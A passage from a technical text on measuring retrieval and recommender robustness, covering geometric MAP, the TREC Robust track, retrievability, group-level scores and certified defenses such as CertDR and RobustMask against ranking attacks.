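Dividing by MAP is meant to remove the effect of a system's average, but it removes only part of it. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.99 between MAP and VNAP, and BERT and ColBERT had the lowest VNAP on all three of their collections. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If every query scored either 1 or 0, VNAP would be exactly $1/MAP - 1$ and would add no information to MAP. A system that answered 20% of queries perfectly would have a VNAP of 4, and one that answered 40% perfectly would have a VNAP of 1.5.

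Geometric MAP multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls the result down a lot. In practice, evaluators average the logarithms and add a small constant ε, because a single score of 0 would otherwise make the whole result 0:

$$gMAP = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\ln(AP_q + \varepsilon)\right) - \varepsilon$$

The constant ε can greatly affect geometric MAP when some queries score zero. Scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a geometric MAP of 0.03 with ε = 0.00001 and 0.10 with ε = 0.001, so a study has to state its ε.

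Doubling a query's AP also raises geometric MAP by about the same factor, whether the AP was low or high. If a query has one relevant document, hardly any user would notice it moving from rank 100 to rank 50, but the move doubles AP from 0.01 to 0.02. This raises geometric MAP about as much as moving the document from rank 2 to rank 1, which doubles AP from 0.5 to 1.

A simpler measure is the share of queries with no relevant result in the top 10. Here are some of Wu and colleagues' results for 249 queries on news articles:

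| Ranker | MAP | Geometric MAP | Queries with nothing relevant in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.216 | 0.095 | 8.0% |
| LambdaMART | 0.217 | 0.096 | 8.4% |
| BERT | 0.211 | 0.107 | 9.2% |
| ColBERT | 0.199 | 0.095 | 14.9% |
| DSSM | 0.122 | 0.063 | 22.1% |

BERT has the highest geometric MAP, but BM25 leaves the fewest queries without a relevant result. The difference between BERT and BM25 is only three queries and could be chance. The difference is clearer for ColBERT, which has the same geometric MAP as BM25 but leaves 37 queries without a relevant result, compared with BM25's 20.

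The average over the worst quarter of queries is easy to explain, but it can't distinguish between rankers that all score 0 on that quarter. On MS MARCO, even ColBERT, the best ranker in the comparison, had nothing labeled relevant in the top 10 for 38% of queries. ColBERT and every other ranker in the comparison would therefore have an MRR@10 of 0 on their worst quarter.

An evaluator who compares the worst quarter of queries before and after an attack also has to decide whether to keep the same queries or choose the worst quarter again afterwards. Suppose an attack changes the scores on four queries from 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The query that was worst before the attack still scores 0.1, so keeping it shows no loss. Choosing again gives a score of 0, a drop of only 0.1, although the first query lost 0.9. Listing the largest losses on individual queries avoids the problem.

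Risk-sensitive measures do this systematically by comparing each query with a baseline system. Lidan Wang, Paul Bennett and Kevyn Collins-Thompson introduced a widely used version in 2012. With $g_q$ for the gain over the baseline on query $q$, which is negative for a loss, and $a$ for the extra weight on losses:

$$U = \frac{1}{|Q|}\left(\sum_{g_q > 0} g_q + (1+a)\sum_{g_q < 0} g_q\right)$$

With system A as the baseline and $a = 1$, system B gains 0.4 on two queries and loses 0.4 on two, so its score is (0.8 − 1.6)/4 = −0.2. With $a = 5$, the score would be −1. The measure suits an operator who wants to replace a search engine without making results worse for the users it already serves well. But a new system is not penalised for failing on a query that the baseline also failed on, so the measure can miss the queries that geometric MAP emphasises. For an attack test, the natural baseline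 is the same system's clean score on each query.

### What the TREC Robust track found

From 2003 to 2005, TREC ran a Robust track that involved no attacks. According to *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2004), its goal was to make retrieval more consistent by focusing on topics that systems handled badly. In TREC, a topic is a written description of what a searcher needs, such as information on how children are being protected from lead in paint and water pipes.

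The track's first year produced strong evidence that tuning systems for the average mostly helped topics that already worked well, sometimes at the expense of weak ones (Voorhees, 2004, *Overview of TREC 2004*). Failure was also hard to measure. The track's new measures emphasised weak topics, but the scores were unstable because a topic on which a system finds almost nothing provides little information.

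The organisers therefore used 250 topics in 2004, one of which they later dropped because it had no relevant documents. They labelled 50 older topics as difficult because the median system had scored low on them but at least one system had scored high. This is a good rule for choosing any set of hard queries, because the high score shows that a search engine can find the relevant documents. Geometric MAP, introduced that year, proved more stable than the earlier measures when computed on the same number of topics.

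Fourteen groups submitted 110 runs. The most promising way to improve weak topics was to use text from outside the collection, usually the web, to find words to add to the query. Adding words, called query expansion, can also do harm. A common method takes the words from the first results of an initial search, so if those results are off-topic, the expanded query moves even further from what the user wanted. In 2005, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in its abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* that query expansion significantly raised MAP but seriously hurt robustness, measured by geometric MAP. Merging the results of several retrieval methods raised geometric MAP again without lowering MAP much.

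The 2005 track took 50 topics that had been difficult on one collection and ran them on another. Their relative difficulty changed, so whether a query is weak depends on the collection as well as the query. Evaluators testing a distribution shift should therefore identify the weak queries again on the new data.

Participants also had to predict which topics their own systems would do badly on. None was particularly good at it in 2004, and in 2005 methods trained on other collections did not generalise well, so operators can't rely on a search engine to automatically identify the queries it handles badly.

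### Documents that no query finds

A relevant document can also be hard to find whatever query people type. Leif Azzopardi and Vishwa Vinay introduced retrievability in 2008 to measure this. In its simplest form, a document's retrievability is the number of queries in a large set that return it in the top K. Computing it requires no relevance labels, so an evaluator can use a query log or generate queries from the documents.

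The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, summarises how unequal these numbers are. With $n$ documents sorted from lowest to highest retrievability $r_i$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,r_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all documents appear equally often. For four documents that appear 1, 1, 1 and 7 times, it is 0.45. If one of the four fills all ten places, it is 0.75, the maximum for four documents.

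The Gini coefficient depends heavily on the number of queries. A thousand queries with ten results each return at most 10,000 different documents, so in a collection of a million, at least 99% never appear and the coefficient is at least 0.99 for every ranker. Values are comparable only if they come from the same collection, queries and K.

Unequal retrievability is not in itself a robustness failure, because it doesn't involve a change between two conditions. Some inequality is also desirable, since spam should be hard to find. A search engine that returned random documents would be useless, but over enough queries it would come close to making all documents equally retrievable.

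However, a change in retrievability can be a failure. If a model update makes most long documents disappear from the top 10 for every query, an evaluator should find out why, even if the average NDCG is stable. The Gini coefficient may not reflect this change, because it stays at 0.45 if the first and last of the four documents swap places. Comparing each document's retrievability before and after the update is safer. The same comparison works for attacks, because it shows how many queries an edited page has entered the top 10 for, including queries the attacker wasn't targeting.

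### Groups of users

For recommenders, the counterpart of a weak query is a user who gets poor recommendations. Individual users are hard to score because many have only one or a few test items, and most score 0 on a top-K metric. The worst quarter of users then scores 0 under every system, so evaluators average over groups instead, such as new users, older users or people who mainly watch documentaries.

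Suppose 5% of users like an unusual kind of film, and an update reduces their NDCG from 0.30 to 0 while everyone else stays at 0.30. The overall score falls only to 0.285, a loss of 5%. The update would pass a 10% limit on overall loss but fail the same limit applied to each group.

When an evaluator tests many groups, the worst one may also be worst by chance. If 20 groups of 50 users have the same true average of 0.30, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest group will typically score about 0.22. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can identify the worst group using half of the users in each group, then score that group on its other half.

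The gap between groups is a poor target on its own because it closes if the better-served group gets worse recommendations. Similarly, a weak system can stay within a limit on performance loss. Each group therefore needs a score before and after the change, as does the system as a whole.

### A guarantee for every permitted edit

An attack test covers only the edits the evaluator tried. Certification instead proves that no harmful edit exists within stated limits.

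For search, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, define certified top-K robustness. A ranker has this property for a query if no permitted edit can lift a document from below rank K into the top K. With $L$ for the ranked list and $S_d$ for all permitted versions of document $d$:

$$\text{rank}(d') > K \quad \text{for every } d \text{ below rank } K \text{ in } L \text{ and every } d' \in S_d$$

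The main score is the certified robust query rate (CRQ), the share of test queries for which the proof succeeds. As with fake profiles, there are far too many permitted versions to check one by one. Both methods below instead use smoothing, which ranks a document by its average score over many randomly changed copies.

### CertDR: averaging over random synonyms

Wu and colleagues' method, CertDR, permits an attacker to replace any word with a synonym from a fixed list. In its experiments the attacker may replace every word in the document. The method works as follows:

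1. Give each word a set of similar words that may stand in for it.
2. Train the ranker on documents in which random substitutes have replaced the words, so that it can cope with such text.
3. Make 1,000 random copies of a document, score each between 0 and 1, and average the scores.
4. Calculate the most that any permitted edit could add to this average.
5. Certify the query if the gap between the documents at ranks K and K + 1 is larger than that amount, plus an allowance for sampling error.

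Step 4 works because similar words have similar sets of substitutes. Suppose "cheap" and "inexpensive" share 99% of theirs. If an attacker replaces one with the other, 99% of the random copies could equally have come from the original document. For ten such replacements the share is $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. At most 9.6% of the copies are new, and none can score above 1, so the average can rise by at most 0.096. In general, with $o_w$ for the smallest overlap between word $w$'s set and that of any of its synonyms:

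$$\text{largest possible rise} = 1 - \prod_{w} o_w$$

The product covers the words the attacker may replace. With 1,000 copies, the sampling allowance is 0.086. If the documents at ranks 10 and 11 have average scores of 0.80 and 0.60, the gap of 0.20 is enough to certify the query against ten such replacements (0.096 + 0.086 = 0.182) but not against 15 (0.140 + 0.086 = 0.226).

Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries on each of two MS MARCO collections, one of whole web documents and one of short passages. The table shows the CRQ.

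| K | BM25, documents | BERT, documents | BM25, passages | BERT, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 15.5% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

The rates are low, but an uncertified query may still be robust, because the proof may be too conservative to certify it. The certified share is therefore a lower limit on the share of robust queries, and the share that survives an attack test is an upper limit, provided both tests use the same ranker, queries and permitted edits. If a method certifies 10% of queries and attacks break 60%, the true share lies between 10% and 40%.

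The rate can also rise with K, as it does for BERT on passages when K goes from 4 to 5. A certificate depends on the gap just below rank K, and for some queries the fifth passage is far ahead of the sixth but close to the fourth.

The 95% confidence level applies to each query separately. In the worst case, about ten of 200 queries could pass by chance, which is more than the six that passed for BERT on documents at K = 10. The number of errors is probably much lower, because most queries won't be right at the boundary, but a small CRQ still needs more random copies to be convincing. Reducing the sampling allowance to a tenth takes 100 times as many copies.

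The certificate applies only to the smoothed ranker, which is less accurate than the original. On the documents, smoothing lowered BERT's MRR@10 from 0.443 to 0.364, a loss of 18%, and to 0.226 without the training in step 2. Smoothing is also slow, since one search with 1,000 copies of each of 100 candidates takes 100,000 model evaluations.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the certified queries with *PRADA*'s synonym attack. It still raised 40% of the attacked documents under CertDR, compared with 97% for BERT without a defense and 57% for BERT trained on altered documents. This is consistent with the certificates, since a document can rise from rank 60 to rank 30 without entering the top 10. But the comparison favors CertDR, because its figure covers only the six certified queries, while the other two cover all 200.

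### RobustMask: hiding most of the words

CertDR's guarantee fails if the attacker uses a word that isn't on the defender's list. RobustMask doesn't need a list. It comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, a different team from the one behind the survey by Liu and colleagues. The method permits any replacement, including misspellings and unrelated words, but limits how many words the attacker may change. It hides a random share of the words in each copy and averages the ranker's scores over the copies. An altered word can affect the average only through copies in which it is visible. If a text has $T$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them and the attacker changes $R$, the share of copies with at least one altered word is

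$$s_R = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

For a passage of 50 words:

| Words changed | Copies affected with 60% of words hidden | Copies affected with 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 19% |
| 5 | 93% | 42% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 85% |

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't rise by more than $s_R$. A query is safe against $R$ changed words if the score gap between ranks K and K + 1 is larger than $s_R$. The algorithm increases $R$ until this test fails, then reports the certified radius, which is the last $R$ that passed divided by the text's length.

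The developers report a CRQ of 58% for the top 10 and say the method certifies over 20% of top-10 candidates against changes to as much as 30% of their words. These rates look high compared with the figures in the table, where changing 30% of a 50-word passage affects at least 85% of the copies. A certificate based on $s_R$ alone would therefore require a gap of more than 0.85 between two neighboring results.

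The developers get a much smaller limit by multiplying $s_R$ by two further factors, both questionable. The first is the average score of the affected copies, which they estimate by sampling random positions in the text. An attacker would choose words that score as high as possible, so a guarantee against every replacement has to allow for a score of 1. The second is the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words, $1/\binom{T}{k}$, which is already part of $s_R$, so the printed formula appears to count it twice. With 20 of 50 words visible, this probability is less than one in 40 trillion, and a limit that small would certify almost any gap. Until someone recalculates the rates without these two factors, they are better read as the developers' claim than as an established guarantee.

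Even if the rates are correct, RobustMask's 58% isn't comparable with CertDR's 9.5%, although the developers compare them. CertDR lets the attacker change every word but only to listed synonyms, while RobustMask allows any new word but only in a limited number of places.

RobustMask's advantage in ranking quality doesn't depend on the proof. Its developers tested both methods on the same BERT-based ranker:

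| Ranker | MS MARCO passages, MRR@10 | TREC 2019, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.343 | 0.712 |
| CertDR | 0.319 | 0.661 |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 0.340 | 0.717 |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 0.341 | 0.715 |

Hiding words does little harm here, probably because BERT learned to fill in hidden words during its original training. RobustMask also needs fewer copies for ranking, since 50, 100 and 200 copies gave similar results.

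It also reduced the success of real attacks. With 60% of words hidden, the success rate of keyword stuffing against BERT in the top-10 test fell from 93% to 33%, and *PRADA*'s fell from 79% to 33%. (The paper's tables label these figures defense success rates, but according to its text, lower values are better.) With 90% hidden, the success rate of all four attacks on BGE, a dense retriever, was 0%. The paper's table of clean scores doesn't include BGE with hidden words, so this result alone is not evidence of a good defense.

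The certificate also doesn't cover some of these attacks, which insert a phrase at the start of a passage and cut the same number of words from the end. It compares the two texts position by position, and the insertion shifts every later word, so nearly all positions count as changed. The lower success rate in the attack test is useful evidence, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

### Certificates for recommenders

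Researchers have also certified factorisation machines, which are common in recommenders. A factorisation machine computes a score by adding up a weight for each feature of a user and item, such as an age group or a film genre, and a weight for each pair of features. In *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines* (2020), Yang Liu and colleagues use this structure to calculate a limit on how far the score can move when an attacker changes a given number of features. If the limit is too small to reverse the model's decision, the prediction is certified. The guarantee covers false data about one user or item, but not fake users in the training data.

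PORE, a 2023 method by Jinyuan Jia and colleagues, provides guarantees against fake users. It trains many recommenders on random samples of the data and combines their recommendations. Few samples contain any given fake user, so the method can guarantee that a minimum number of a user's original recommendations remain, whatever ratings the fake users give. If eight of ten are guaranteed, an attacker may still be able to place a product in one of the other two positions. The guarantee is therefore more useful against attacks on overall quality than against the promotion of a single item.

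### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for synonym substitutions doesn't protect against an added sentence, a hidden instruction to a language model or a thousand fake links. A certificate for five changed words doesn't cover six. Both search methods also leave the query unchanged, so a typing error can still ruin the results.

Certified top-K robustness restricts movement into the top K but not within it. With K = 10, substituting a few synonyms may still move a spam page from rank 10 to rank 1. Certifying several values of K for the same query would show where such jumps are possible.

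The proof also assumes a fixed list of candidates from the first-stage retriever, 100 per query in CertDR's experiments. An edit to a page outside that list could get it retrieved and then ranked first. A guarantee for the whole search engine would have to cover the retriever too.

Finally, a certified ranking may still be bad. A ranker that always put the same ten pages first would have a CRQ of 100% and would also pass the typo tests. If those pages are irrelevant, the certificate only guarantees that no permitted edit will let a better page replace them. Evaluators should also report the share of queries that are certified and have a relevant result in the top 10.
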